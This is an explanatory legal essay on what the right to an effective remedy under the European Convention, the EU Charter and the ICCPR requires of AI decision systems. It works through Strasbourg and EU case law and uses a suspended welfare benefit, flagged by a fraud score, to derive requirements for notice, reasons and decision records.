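# What the right to an effective remedy demands of AI system design and record-keeping

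## The right to an effective remedy and the tests courts apply

The right to an effective remedy entitles a person with a plausible complaint of a human rights violation to take it to a domestic authority that can examine its substance and grant relief if the complaint is justified. Most major human rights instruments include this right in some form. It guarantees a procedure rather than a particular outcome, so a remedy can be effective even if the person does not obtain the benefit, visa or job that an authority refused them.

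Public bodies and companies now use AI in decisions of that kind. The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states, is the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights. Its *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for officials in those states, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This inference distinguishes AI from simpler software, which only executes rules that people wrote. The provider develops or supplies the system, and the deployer uses it on people. For example, a firm that sells a fraud-scoring tool is a provider, and the welfare office that runs it on claimants is a deployer.

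The main treaties on the right to an effective remedy predate modern AI. As of January 2026, the European Court of Human Rights had not ruled directly on AI, though it had dealt with facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). The law therefore starts from tests that judges developed in other disputes, many about prisoners' letters, police surveillance and deportation.

### The treaty texts

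Article 8 of the UN General Assembly's *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) gives everyone the right to an effective remedy "by the competent national tribunals" for violations of the fundamental rights that their constitution or laws grant them. The Declaration is a resolution, so it created no treaty obligation. Article 2(3) of the UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), in force since 1976, binds the states that join it. They undertake to provide an effective remedy even where the violator acted in an official capacity, to have a competent authority decide the claim, and to enforce any remedy granted. The authority may be judicial, administrative or legislative, or any other body competent under national law. States also undertake "to develop the possibilities of judicial remedy", so the Covenant encourages judicial remedies but does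 not require them.

The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, interprets the clause in *General Comment No. 31* (2004). Its general comments carry interpretive weight but do not bind states as the treaty does. The Committee asks for accessible remedies, adapted to the special vulnerability of some people, particularly children. States must investigate allegations promptly and thoroughly through independent and impartial bodies, and failure to investigate can itself be a breach. They must stop ongoing violations and sometimes order interim measures to prevent harm from continuing while a complaint is pending. A state that does not provide reparation has not met its duty. The Committee adds that violations still occur in countries whose law contains the appropriate remedy, presumably because the remedies do not work in practice.

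Most of the detailed tests below come from Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights (1950), which guarantees an effective remedy "before a national authority". The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against states only after complainants have used up the remedies at home. In *Kudła v. Poland* (2000), the Court explained that Article 13 is meant to let people obtain relief nationally before they have to turn to the Court. A complainant can rely on Article 13 only together with another Convention right. For automated decisions, that will often be the right to respect for private life in Article 8, which covers the collection and processing of personal data.

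The registry of the European Court of Human Rights summarises the case law in its *Guide on Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which does not bind the judges. The registry has since updated the guide to 31 August 2026. The cases listed for the next revision on the Court's *Article 13* page concern detention conditions and slow tax proceedings. Most of the leading judgments on the general tests date from between 1983 and 2000.

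Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights goes further than Article 13 by guaranteeing an effective remedy "before a tribunal". The official explanations, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 47* page prints beside the text, describe the first paragraph as based on Article 13 but "more extensive", because EU law guarantees a remedy before a court. The explanations are not law, but they are a tool for interpreting the Charter. Article 47 also guarantees a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time, the possibility of advice and representation, and legal aid where a person could not otherwise get effective access to justice.

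Article 25 of the American Convention on Human Rights (1969) guarantees simple and prompt recourse, or any other effective recourse, to a competent court or tribunal. It protects rights under national law as well as those in the Convention.

The Declaration, the EU Charter and the American Convention call for a tribunal, while the Covenant and Article 13 accept any competent authority. An independent complaints board with power to overturn a benefit decision could in principle satisfy Article 13, but where EU law governs the matter, the claimant must also be able to go to court.

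Two qualifications narrow the gap. First, the Strasbourg court also requires a judicial remedy in some cases. In *Ramirez Sanchez v. France* (2006), it found a breach because a prisoner could not challenge before a judicial body the decisions that had prolonged his solitary confinement over eight years. Second, Article 6(1) of the Convention gives a right of access to a court in criminal cases and in disputes over civil rights and obligations. Its safeguards are stricter than those of Article 13 and absorb them where both apply. The Court has long treated many disputes over welfare benefits as disputes about civil rights, so many of the decisions that people now contest will fall under Article 6(1).

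The European texts differ in reach too. Article 13 applies only to Convention rights. Article 47 covers every right EU law guarantees, including rights in ordinary legislation such as data protection rules, but binds the member states only when they are implementing EU law.

### An arguable claim

In *Boyle and Rice v. the United Kingdom* (1988), a case about prison visits and letters, the Court held that Article 13 requires states to provide a remedy only for grievances that are "arguable" in terms of the Convention. The Court declined to define "arguable" in the abstract and instead looks at the facts and legal issues of each claim. But a "manifestly ill-founded" complaint, one without even the appearance of justification, can hardly be arguable.

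A complaint need only be arguable for Article 13 to apply, a threshold well short of proof. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the Court reasoned that people must be able to lodge a complaint with an authority before they can establish a violation there, so Article 13 cannot depend on a violation having occurred. In *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), the Court found that night flights at Heathrow had not breached the right to private life and home, but still accepted that the complaint had been arguable.

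In *Halford v. the United Kingdom* (1997), Alison Halford, a senior police officer, complained that the authorities had intercepted calls on her home telephone. Her evidence did not establish a reasonable likelihood of surveillance on that line, so she had no arguable claim about it, and Article 13 did not help her on that point. A job applicant who merely suspects that software scored and rejected them could fail for the same reason, because only the deployer holds the facts they need. This is an inference from *Halford*, and the Court has not held it.

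### Independence, binding powers and procedural safeguards

The authority that provides a remedy need not be a court. If it is another kind of body, the European Court of Human Rights looks at that body's powers and the safeguards it gives the complainant to decide whether the remedy is effective. The Court has applied this test to ombudsmen, ministers and a parliamentary commission.

*Khan v. the United Kingdom* (2000) applied the test of independence to complaints about police conduct made to the Police Complaints Authority. The local chief constable had discretion over whether to refer a complaint to the Authority. The Secretary of State played an important role in appointing and paying its members and could dismiss them in some circumstances. The Court held that this system was not independent enough. Both defects are structural because they concern who controls which complaints reach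 the reviewer and who controls the reviewer's job.

The power to grant redress is a separate requirement. In *Silver and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1983), prisoners complained that the authorities had interfered with their correspondence. They could go to a Board of Visitors, which could not enforce its conclusions, or to the Parliamentary Commissioner, who could not issue a binding decision granting redress, but the Court found neither sufficient. A non-judicial body must normally be able to make legally binding decisions, and in *Zazanis v. Greece* (2004) the Court rejected a commission with purely advisory powers.

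The prisoners in *Silver* could also petition the responsible minister, who did have power to act. The Court considered him insufficiently independent to decide a complaint about the validity of an instruction he had issued himself, since he would be judge in his own cause. It considered him independent enough to decide a complaint that staff had misapplied a valid instruction.

*Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996) added procedural requirements. The government wanted to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal on national security grounds. An advisory panel reviewed the order, but he had no right to legal representation before it. The panel could give the Home Secretary only non-binding advice, which was not disclosed to Chahal. The Court found these safeguards insufficient for Article 13. In *Csüllög v. Hungary* (2011), it said more broadly that an effective remedy must generally be fair, which includes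 equality of arms (a reasonable chance for each side to present its case without substantial disadvantage).

### Examination of the merits

Even an independent and powerful reviewer can fail to provide an effective remedy by applying the wrong test. In *Smith and Grady v. the United Kingdom* (1999), the Royal Air Force had discharged two of its members because of their homosexuality. They sought judicial review, and the English courts asked whether the policy behind the discharge was irrational. The European Court of Human Rights found this threshold so high that it effectively excluded the Convention question of whether the interference answered a pressing social need and was proportionate to its aims. Article 13 requires the domestic authority to examine the merits of the Convention complaint, and the English courts had not been able to do so.

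The Court had earlier accepted the same procedure, judicial review, as an effective remedy in *Soering v. the United Kingdom* (1989) and *Vilvarajah and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1991), because English judges could assess the reasonableness of an extradition or expulsion in light of the kind of factors the applicants relied on in Strasbourg. Effectiveness therefore depends on whether the reviewer can examine the substance of the particular complaint, not on what the procedure is called.

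Two Bulgarian cases show how a review can miss the substance of a complaint. In *Hasan and Chaush v. Bulgaria* (2000), Bulgaria's Supreme Court checked only whether the competent body had issued a decree on the leadership of the Muslim community, and treated the government's discretion as unlimited beyond that. In *Glas Nadezhda EOOD and Elenkov v. Bulgaria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held that a remedy falls short if the authority reformulates the complaint or leaves out an essential element of it. An appeals office would have the same defect as the review in *Hasan and Chaush* if it confirmed that the correct department sent the decision letter but never examined whether the decision was justified.

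A remedy can be effective even if the complainant loses. In *Amann v. Switzerland* (2000), the Swiss Federal Court had dismissed all of the applicant's claims, but the European Court of Human Rights found the remedy effective because the Federal Court had jurisdiction over the complaints and had examined them properly.

### Accessibility and promptness

A remedy also has to be open to the person who needs it. In *Petkov and Others v. Bulgaria* (2009), parliamentary candidates could contest an election result before the Constitutional Court only if one of a limited group of persons and bodies referred the matter. Access can also fail because of timing. In *Camenzind v. Switzerland* (1997), the federal court refused to examine the part of the applicant's complaint about the search of his home because the search was over and no longer affected him. The Court found a breach. But direct personal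 access is not always necessary. In *Lithgow and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1986), the Court accepted a statutory scheme in which a representative brought the dispute before an arbitral tribunal on behalf of all the shareholders.

Confusion about which court should hear a claim can also leave a person without a remedy. The mother in *Mosendz v. Ukraine* (2013) sought damages over her son's death during military service. A court told her to use the administrative procedure. She did and won, but the higher courts then held that the case belonged in the civil courts. By then, more than five years had passed and she had no standing judgment on her claim.

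The Court sets no general deadline for remedies, but asks whether a remedy can help the particular complainant in time. In *Kadiķis v. Latvia (no. 2)* (2006), the applicant served fifteen days in detention, while the authority competent to hear his complaint had fifteen or thirty days to answer, with possible extensions. A reply within the legal time limit could therefore have come after his release.

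The same reasoning decides whether a remedy after the event is good enough. In *M.S. v. Sweden* (1997), the Court accepted later civil and criminal proceedings as a remedy for a limited disclosure of medical data from one public authority to another. It did not accept a later appeal against refusals to authorise public assemblies in *Bączkowski and Others v. Poland* (2007), because the appeal could succeed only after the planned date had passed. Its strictest rule is that when people face expulsion to a country where they risk death or torture, the remedy must automatically suspend their removal.

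A remedy must meet all these requirements in practice as well as in law. A government that relies on a remedy has to show that it works, for instance by citing decisions in similar cases. The state must also enforce any remedy a complainant wins.

### Several remedies that suffice only together

National systems rarely offer one body that meets every test, but the Court has accepted since *Silver* that domestic remedies taken together may satisfy Article 13 even where no single one does. The standard example is *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), in which a man lost a post at a naval museum after a secret security check. He could turn to an ombudsman and to the Chancellor of Justice, but neither could bind the authorities. A narrow majority of the Court found the available remedies sufficient in combination. Because secret vetting limits any remedy, the Court requires only that a remedy in such settings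 be as effective as the context allows.

The doctrine of combined remedies is narrower than it looks. In *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014) the Court explained that it generally means remedies that a person can use in sequence or in parallel and that serve different aspects of redress, such as a civil action for compensation beside a criminal one. Outside a field like secret vetting, it is not clear that two advisory bodies can together replace one binding decision. The Court also leaves it to the government to argue that remedies are sufficient in combination. In *Sürmeli v. Germany* (2006) it did not assess four remedies together because the government had neither alleged nor shown that any combination of them would satisfy Article 13.

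### The margin of appreciation

Article 13 requires states to provide an effective remedy but leaves them largely free to decide how. The European Court of Human Rights calls this discretion the margin of appreciation, and justifies it by reasoning that national authorities are better placed than an international court to judge local needs and conditions. A state may, for example, send complaints about benefit decisions to a specialised tribunal, or to an administrative board and then the ordinary courts. Article 13 does not guarantee a way to challenge a national law as such.

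The margin of appreciation varies with the right at stake and narrows where a measure touches a particularly intimate aspect of private life or seriously threatens a right. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), on the police retention of DNA profiles and fingerprints, the Court held that a state claiming a pioneer role in developing new technologies bears "special responsibility" for striking the right balance. The Council of Europe handbook applies both points to AI. It predicts that states will have some latitude in regulating businesses' use of AI but much less where a system poses serious risks to human rights, though no court has yet decided how much less.

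Scholars consider the doctrine unsettled even apart from AI. *Setting the Scene*, the opening chapter of a book on Article 13, notes that despite the abundance of cases, the content and scope of the obligations remain considerably uncertain, and the judges disagree about how the article should develop. Plavšić (2026), in *The Right to an Effective Remedy*, points to the lack of a clear methodology in the Court's treatment of Article 13 complaints. The individual tests rest on firm authority, but any prediction about how the Court would combine them in a new kind of case lacks that support and calls for some caution.

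### How the duty reaches private companies

Human rights treaties bind states. The Council of Europe handbook explains that the European Convention places no direct obligations on businesses that are not carrying out a public function, and that nobody can bring a complaint against a bank or an employer in Strasbourg. The Convention affects such companies indirectly, because states have "positive obligations" to take reasonable steps to protect people from one another, as well as a duty not to violate rights themselves.

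In *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), a private individual had sexually abused a sixteen-year-old girl with a mental disability. Because of a gap in Dutch criminal law, neither she nor her father could lodge the complaint required for a prosecution. The Court held the Netherlands responsible for the gap in its law rather than for the man's act, and found a violation of her right to private life partly because she lacked a sufficient remedy. Under *E. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2002), a state is responsible if it fails to take reasonably available measures that had a real prospect of changing the outcome or mitigating the harm.

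Similarly, the UN Human Rights Committee says that the Covenant has no direct effect between private parties, but that a state can violate it by failing to exercise due diligence to prevent, investigate or redress harm caused by private entities. The Committee names work and housing as fields in which states must protect individuals from discrimination, and companies now use automated screening in both.

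Article 13 requires somewhat less when the complaint is that the authorities failed to protect someone from a third party. It may not always oblige the authorities to investigate the allegations themselves, but there must still be a mechanism for establishing whether state officials or bodies are liable for their part in the breach. The liability at issue is the state's, which matters for anyone who hopes to use Article 13 against an AI company.

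A company's conduct may also count as the state's own if the state owns or controls the company, or if the company acts as the state's agent. This could apply to a contractor that assesses disability claims for a ministry, but normally not to a lender that scores its own customers.

The right to an effective remedy therefore applies to the lender through national or EU legislation on matters such as data protection, equal treatment, consumer credit and AI. An affected person enforces that legislation against the company. The treaty standard applies to the state, which must give that person adequate rights to enforce.

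## How those tests turn into requirements on an AI system

The treaties and judgments on effective remedies contain no specifications for software. Getting from them to a demand such as "keep the input data" takes an argument, and the courts have endorsed only part of it. It runs as follows:

1. A remedy must work in practice.
2. It works only if the affected person has the minimum means to challenge the decision.
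3. Where an AI system makes or shapes the decision, those means exist only if someone designed them in.
4. The state must therefore see to it that someone does.

The European Court of Human Rights has held the first two claims, but it has never ruled on the whole argument. The third claim is about technology, and the fourth combines the other three with the state's general duty to secure rights.

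### A suspended benefit

Suppose a welfare office suspends a benefit whenever a fraud score reaches 0.65, and one claimant scores 0.71. The score starts from a base of 0.20. The system adds 0.30 for a mismatch between declared and recorded income, 0.15 for a recent change of address and 0.06 for a late form.

The mismatch is an error. One employer record appears twice in the office's data, so the claimant seems to earn more than they declared. Without the mismatch, the score would be 0.41 and the payments would continue.

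The claimant could probably resolve this with a payslip if told that income was the problem. If the letter mentions only "irregularities", the claimant may well assume the problem is the move or the late form. The claimant did move and the form was late, so disputing either would not help.

### From a working remedy to the means of challenge

It is settled law that a remedy must be effective in practice. In *Akdivar and Others v. Turkey* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights said that it must look realistically at the setting in which a remedy operates and at the applicant's personal circumstances. In *A.B. v. the Netherlands* (2002), it took into account that the authorities had not properly carried out court orders to repair prisons. A person whose income has just stopped may therefore get no more use from two hundred pages of model documentation than from no response at all.

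The second premise comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Csüllög v. Hungary* (2011). Zsigmond Csüllög was serving five years for conspiracy to murder. Hungarian prisons sorted inmates into four security grades by the threat they posed, based on factors such as their offence, record, personality, contacts and any other criminal proceedings. The authorities put Csüllög in the highest grade and kept him under a special security regime for about two years. He was held in solitary confinement, though the Court considered his isolation only partial, and was handcuffed whenever he left his cell. The authorities reviewed and extended the placement at regular intervals but never gave reasons. The government later explained that the prison had heard of an escape plan, and that some of the supporting information was a state secret.

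Csüllög complained to the public prosecutors. The county office answered that it had no power over such placements. The Court accepted that the prosecutors were independent of the prison service, but doubted that they could do more than check the legality of decisions that rested on secret information. It held that without proper information about the reasons, the prisoner could not challenge the classification and the prosecutors could not review it. It found a violation of Article 13 taken together with the ban on inhuman treatment in Article 3.

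The judgment's general rule is that a remedy is effective only if the person has "the minimum conditions" for challenging a decision that restricts their Convention rights. The Court added that the authorities could have given the necessary information without fully disclosing their sources. After visiting Hungary in 1999, the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee had similarly recommended giving written reasons that left out what the prison reasonably needed to withhold for security. By analogy, a welfare office could keep the details of its fraud model confidential and still tell the claimant that two income figures do not match.

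*Csüllög* is a close precedent in that it concerned a risk classification that nobody explained. But the Court had already found the prison regime inhuman and degrading, and it might accept less detailed information where less is at stake. Still, the rule as worded covers any decision that restricts Convention rights. The Council of Europe handbook notes that the provision of social services can interfere with the rights to private life and to property, so the claimant could probably show that the rule covers the suspension.

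### Why the means have to be designed in

An official who suspends a benefit usually leaves traces without trying to, such as a note in the file or an email to a colleague, and a tribunal can call the official as a witness. A scoring system leaves only the records somebody set it up to keep. If the office stores only "0.71, suspend", the breakdown of the score may be gone by the time the claimant complains. So may the duplicate employer record, if a routine clean-up has merged it with the other one. If the provider has since updated the model, the original inputs could produce a different score.

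The handbook adds that AI systems rely on large datasets and several upstream suppliers, so a person may be unable to tell whose act caused the harm. In the example, the responsible party could be the employer, the office that imported the record twice or the provider whose software did not detect the duplicate.

"Only if someone designed them in" is a little too strong, because somebody must plan for the challenge before the decision, but can do so either in the software or in the office's procedures. On appeal, the office could discard the score and decide again, from payslips and bank statements, whether the claimant is entitled to the benefit. Nobody would then need to explain the 0.71, but the claimant would still need to know that income is at issue to bring the right papers.

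The fourth step needs little argument where the deployer is a public body. The welfare office is part of the state, and it is safe to infer that the state cannot escape Article 13 by pointing out that the software it bought keeps no data. Where the deployer is a private company, the state must take reasonable steps to protect people. The handbook suggests that a failure to address opaque AI decision-making could raise the question of whether the state should have acted. How much regulation this duty requires is far less certain.

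### What the EU's highest court held on self-learning systems

In *Ligue des droits humains*, decided on 21 June 2022, the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union directly connected the opacity of AI to the loss of a remedy. A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged Belgium's law on passenger name records, the data that airlines hold about bookings. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send these records to a national passenger information unit, which automatically screens them for people whom the authorities should examine more closely in connection with terrorism or serious crime. The unit may compare the records with certain databases or assess them against "pre-determined criteria".

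The Court found the directive compatible with the EU Charter, which the digital rights network EDRi regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), but it read limits into the directive. According to the ruling as IEU Monitoring reproduces it, a unit assessing passengers against the pre-determined criteria may not use AI in "self-learning systems" that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review.

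The Court relied first on the wording of the directive, which requires pre-determined criteria. Criteria that a system revises as it learns do not meet that requirement. The Court added that, because AI technology is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged a particular passenger. Using such technology may therefore deprive people of their right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the Charter, especially if they want to challenge the result as discriminatory.

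The prohibition binds only passenger information units, in one part of their work, and concerns only systems that modify themselves unsupervised. It does not apply to a welfare office, and its wording would not cover a fraud model that the provider trained once and then froze. The reasoning about opacity extends further, since a frozen model can be just as hard to understand. But that reasoning was an additional ground for interpreting a single directive, and it was worded cautiously ("may deprive"), so a lawyer who cited it against the fraud score would be arguing by analogy.

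The judgment also describes what a remedy requires when the screening is lawful. The authorities must enable flagged passengers to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. Once a case is in court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to do so too, unless state security is at stake.

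### The AI treaty and its status

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, turns much of the inference into treaty text. Three of its articles bear on remedies:

- **Article 9** requires states to have measures that make those responsible for AI systems answerable for adverse impacts on human rights. The handbook gives examples such as liability rules and, in the public sector, procedures for contesting decisions.
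- **Article 14** requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems. States must ensure that relevant information about systems with a potentially significant effect on human rights is documented and, where appropriate, reaches the affected persons. That information must be sufficient for them to contest decisions that the system made or substantially informed. People must also have an effective possibility to complain to the competent authorities.
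- **Article 15** requires effective procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects human rights. The treaty's explanatory report mentions review by a human, before or after the decision, as an example. States must also seek to ensure, as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human.

Article 14 comes close to stating the second and third premises as a rule, but it requires a state to provide these remedies only to the extent that its international obligations already do. Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights already binds the members of the Council of Europe, so for them the new treaty changes little about who is entitled to a remedy. It mainly adds detail about the information that a remedy depends on. The treaty also exempts national defence and, on certain conditions, activities that protect national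 security interests.

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of three months or slightly more, as the Council of Europe explained when Canada and Japan signed. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the European Union's ratification on 15 May 2026. Albania's signature a month later brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). At the start of September 2026, the EU's was still the only ratification in the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*. The EU is not a Council of Europe member state, so the treaty still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them by member states.

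The same register records that the EU intends to apply the treaty to private companies through its own AI Act. A claimant or loan applicant in the EU would therefore normally rely on the Act and on data protection law. The treaty would matter mostly for interpreting those laws.

### Guidance for officials and companies

The Council of Europe handbook of January 2026 derives requirements for AI systems from the right to an effective remedy more directly than any court has. Its chapter on immigration starts from judgments requiring that people facing removal receive enough information to use the available procedures and substantiate their complaints. It concludes that transparency about AI in border control is necessary for the right to an effective remedy. The chapter on welfare finds an interference with that right where a lack of transparency deprives people of an explanation or the chance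 to appeal. The handbook is not binding, and its drafters expressly declined to predict the outcome of future cases, but it shows that a committee of the member states' own human rights experts considers the argument sound.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set a softer standard for companies. Principle 31 lists criteria for effective non-judicial grievance mechanisms, which range from state ombudsmen to a company's own complaints desk. Such a mechanism should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights and a source of continuous learning. A company-run mechanism should also be based on dialogue with the people meant to use it.

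Some of these words are more specific than they sound. "Predictable" requires a known procedure with an indicative time frame for each stage. "Equitable" means that complainants have reasonable access to the information, advice and expertise they need to take part on fair and informed terms, which is close to the rule in *Csüllög*. Continuous learning has no real counterpart in the Article 13 tests. In the suspended benefit case, it would require the office to search for other duplicated employer records as well as correct the one claimant's file.

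Principle 31 requires less decision-making power than Article 13, because the mechanism does not have to issue binding decisions. The official commentary says a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide it alone. Companies should instead seek agreed solutions, and use an independent third party if a complaint needs adjudication.

### Objections to the inference

The European Court of Human Rights said in *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) that Article 13 does not prescribe any particular form of remedy. In *Csüllög*, it repeated that states have discretion immediately after setting out the rule on minimum conditions. If Article 13 does not always require a state to provide a court, it may seem odd to derive from it a duty to store a fraud model's inputs.

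But states have discretion only over how they provide relief, and only within the Convention's requirements. Hungary could choose prosecutors over judges to hear prisoners' complaints, but it lost because the prosecutors lacked the information and power to do the job. Similarly, the welfare office may decide how the claimant finds out about the income mismatch. It could store the breakdown of every score, use a simpler model or have a caseworker redo the calculation by hand. This discretion rules out any claim that Article 13 requires a specific explanation method (a technique for explaining why a model gave an output), but not the claim that the claimant must be able to find out about the mismatch.

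A second objection is that human officials are opaque too. People often do not know why they made a decision, and the reasons they write down may be rationalisations. If the law accepts such reasons from a caseworker, it is not obvious why it should require more of a machine.

*Csüllög* largely answers this, because the decision-makers there were human. The Court asked whether the prisoner had enough information to challenge the prison authorities, and did not excuse them because their thinking was opaque. The same test, not a stricter one, applies to an AI system. The philosopher Uwe Peters, whose 2023 article the Council of Europe handbook cites, also disputes that humans and AI systems are equally opaque. He argues that people who give reasons tend to adjust their later conduct to fit them, so their reasons partly predict what they will do next. AI explanation systems lack this feature.

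Human and software errors also differ in scale. A caseworker who misreads employer records affects their own cases, while a faulty rule in a scoring system affects everyone whose data trigger it. The equality committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) has warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge". But software can also be more open than an official. The example score is a sum of four numbers, and no official could account for a hunch as exactly. Opacity depends on the system, so the objection is right about some comparisons.

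The third objection, which is harder to answer, is that even a completely opaque first decision may be acceptable if a proper court hears the case later. Strasbourg law gives this considerable support. Under Article 6, since *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), a body that decides first need not offer all the guarantees of a fair trial if a court with full jurisdiction can review its decision. The Court has also accepted remedies after the event under Article 13, as in the Swedish case about the disclosure of medical data.

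A later hearing can cure an opaque decision only if the court has something to examine. In *Csüllög*, later review by independent prosecutors made no difference. If the office has kept no record of the inputs, the judge knows as little as the claimant, and the outcome may depend on missing data, as in *I v. Finland* (2008), where a hospital's access logs were incomplete. People also need enough information to decide whether to appeal, which is why the EU court required an intelligible explanation before any lawsuit.

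Delay and expense can also make a remedy less effective. A claimant who cannot pay this month's rent gains little from a judgment next year. O'Sullivan (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the right to an effective remedy*, observes that Australia has relied heavily on class actions and judicial review to deal with automated decisions, and questions whether these should be the primary route. She notes that UN human rights bodies stress administrative remedies because they are accessible, affordable and timely. She points to merits review, in which a body reconsiders the decision itself, and to ombudsmen and anti-discrimination commissions.

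Still, the objection is partly right, because Article 13 probably does not require a complete explanation in the first letter. The office could send a short notice that identifies the income mismatch and produce the details on appeal, as long as it has preserved them and the appeal comes in time to help.

### From legal test to system requirement

The tests in the first column of the table come from Strasbourg judgments, none of which concerned an AI system. The requirements in the third column are inferences from those tests, and a state could meet most of the requirements in more than one way. A decision record is the stored data that lets someone reconstruct one decision.

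| Legal test | Judgments | What the system and its deployer must make possible | In the suspended-benefit case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguable claim | *Boyle and Rice*, *Halford* | The person learns that a system contributed to the decision | The letter states that a fraud score led to the suspension and where to complain |
| Minimum means to challenge | *Csüllög* | The person receives reasons specific enough to dispute | The letter identifies the income mismatch |
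| Equality of arms | *Csüllög* | The person can see the data on which the deployer relies | The claimant sees both copies of the employer record |
| Examination of the merits | *Smith and Grady*, *Hasan and Chaush* | The reviewer has a decision record and may question the score itself | The reviewer checks the income figure, as well as whether 0.71 exceeds 0.65 |
| Independence | *Khan*, *Silver* | Complaints reach a reviewer whom the system's operators do not control | The fraud team can neither block the complaint nor decide it |
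| Binding power | *Silver*, *Zazanis* | The reviewer can override the output, and the override takes effect | Payments restart even while the system still shows 0.71 |
| Promptness | *Kadiķis* | Staff can retrieve the record quickly enough for relief to help | The reviewer can decide before the claimant falls behind with the rent |
| Effectiveness in practice | *Akdivar* | People in the claimant's position can use the procedure, and the deployer can show that it works | The office offers help by phone and can show how often reviewers reverse suspensions |
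| Appropriate relief | *Silver* | The deployer can correct the data, recalculate and undo the consequences | The office removes the duplicate, the score falls to 0.41 and the claimant receives the missed payments |

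## Notice of the decision and a route to complain

The claimant whose benefit was suspended knows something has gone wrong because the money stops. Other people never notice what a system has done to them. A fraud model may flag someone for an inspection that never takes place, or a hiring tool may rank an application so low that nobody opens it. These people cannot ask for reasons or correct the data, and the deadline for an appeal can pass before they hear of the decision.

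People who don't know what was done to them also have a weaker claim, as Alison Halford's failed complaint about her home telephone shows. The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with this problem mainly in cases about secret surveillance, where the state has the strongest justification for not telling the people affected.

### When the state may stay silent

The leading judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Zakharov complained that Russian law gave the security service direct access to mobile phone calls. The Court described notice of interception as "inextricably linked" to the effectiveness of remedies before the courts. But it did not require notice in every case, because a threat can outlast the surveillance by decades and notifying everyone affected could expose working methods or even agents. The authorities should inform the person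 once the surveillance has ended and they can do so without jeopardising its purpose, a rule that goes back to *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978). In *Klass*, the Court accepted a German law of this kind, under which an independent commission decided whether to notify.

Russia never notified people that it had intercepted their communications. The European Court of Human Rights observed that they were unlikely to learn of an interception unless prosecutors used it in evidence or somebody leaked it. Russian courts had rejected Zakharov's complaint because he had not proved that anyone had intercepted his calls, a burden the European Court called "virtually impossible to satisfy" without notice or access to documents. The government cited domestic decisions to show that its remedies worked, but all except one concerned searches and seizures, which the people affected already knew about.

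The Court found a violation of Article 8, the right to private life, and saw no need to examine Article 13 separately. Notice is therefore formally part of the test for whether a surveillance law respects private life, although the reasons for requiring it concern remedies.

A state can do without notice if it provides a body that anyone may approach on suspicion alone. In *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a system that never notified people, because the Investigatory Powers Tribunal could hear anyone who suspected interception. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about the bulk interception of communications, sets out the conditions for such a substitute. The body must be independent of the executive, and its procedure must be fair and, as far as possible, adversarial. It must give reasoned, binding decisions,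 including orders to stop unlawful interception and destroy the material. The Court thought that this could protect people even better than notification. It still found the British regime in breach of Article 8 because of other defects, such as the lack of independent authorisation.

No court has extended these rules to AI decisions in general. If one did, the welfare office would have trouble justifying a failure to give notice of a finished suspension, since a letter about it would not expose any agents. The office could have a better argument for delaying notice of an ongoing fraud investigation.

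The British model also requires that the tribunal can search the system's records by person and find every flag, including those that led to nothing. Otherwise, it cannot answer someone who complains on suspicion alone. A deployer that records only completed decisions could not support such a tribunal.

### The Dutch risk reports

The Hague District Court (2020) has come closest of any court to applying this reasoning to an automated welfare system, in its judgment on Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI). Dutch authorities used SyRI to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. It linked up to 17 categories of data from several public bodies. A secret risk model gave points for each indicator, and a case that reached the cut-off became a potential hit. After further analysis, the labour inspectorate could submit a "risk report" on the person.

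The SyRI legislation did not require anyone to tell a person that a risk report had been made about them. The authorities announced each SyRI project in the Government Gazette, and people could ask what the register of risk reports held on them, but that right helped only those who already had a reason to ask. Others found out only if an investigation followed, which did not always happen. The report could stay in the register for two years. The participating agencies could use it for up to 20 months, and the police and prosecutors could learn of it on request.

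The state argued that a risk report was not a decision, because an agency still had to examine the discrepancy before taking any step with legal consequences. The court agreed that the use of SyRI was not in itself intended to have legal effect. But it found that a report significantly affected the person's private life, even if no investigation or penalty followed. The court had difficulty seeing how people could defend themselves against a report in these circumstances, and held that the legislation breached Article 8 because it was not sufficiently transparent and verifiable. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the state did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

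The court weighed the missing notice together with the model's secrecy and the quantity of data, so the ruling does not establish that the lack of notice alone would have made SyRI unlawful. The court also declined to decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under EU data protection law. The most useful finding for a designer is that a stored flag visible to other agencies may affect a person long before anyone makes a formal decision, and perhaps even if nobody ever does.

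### The EU AI Act

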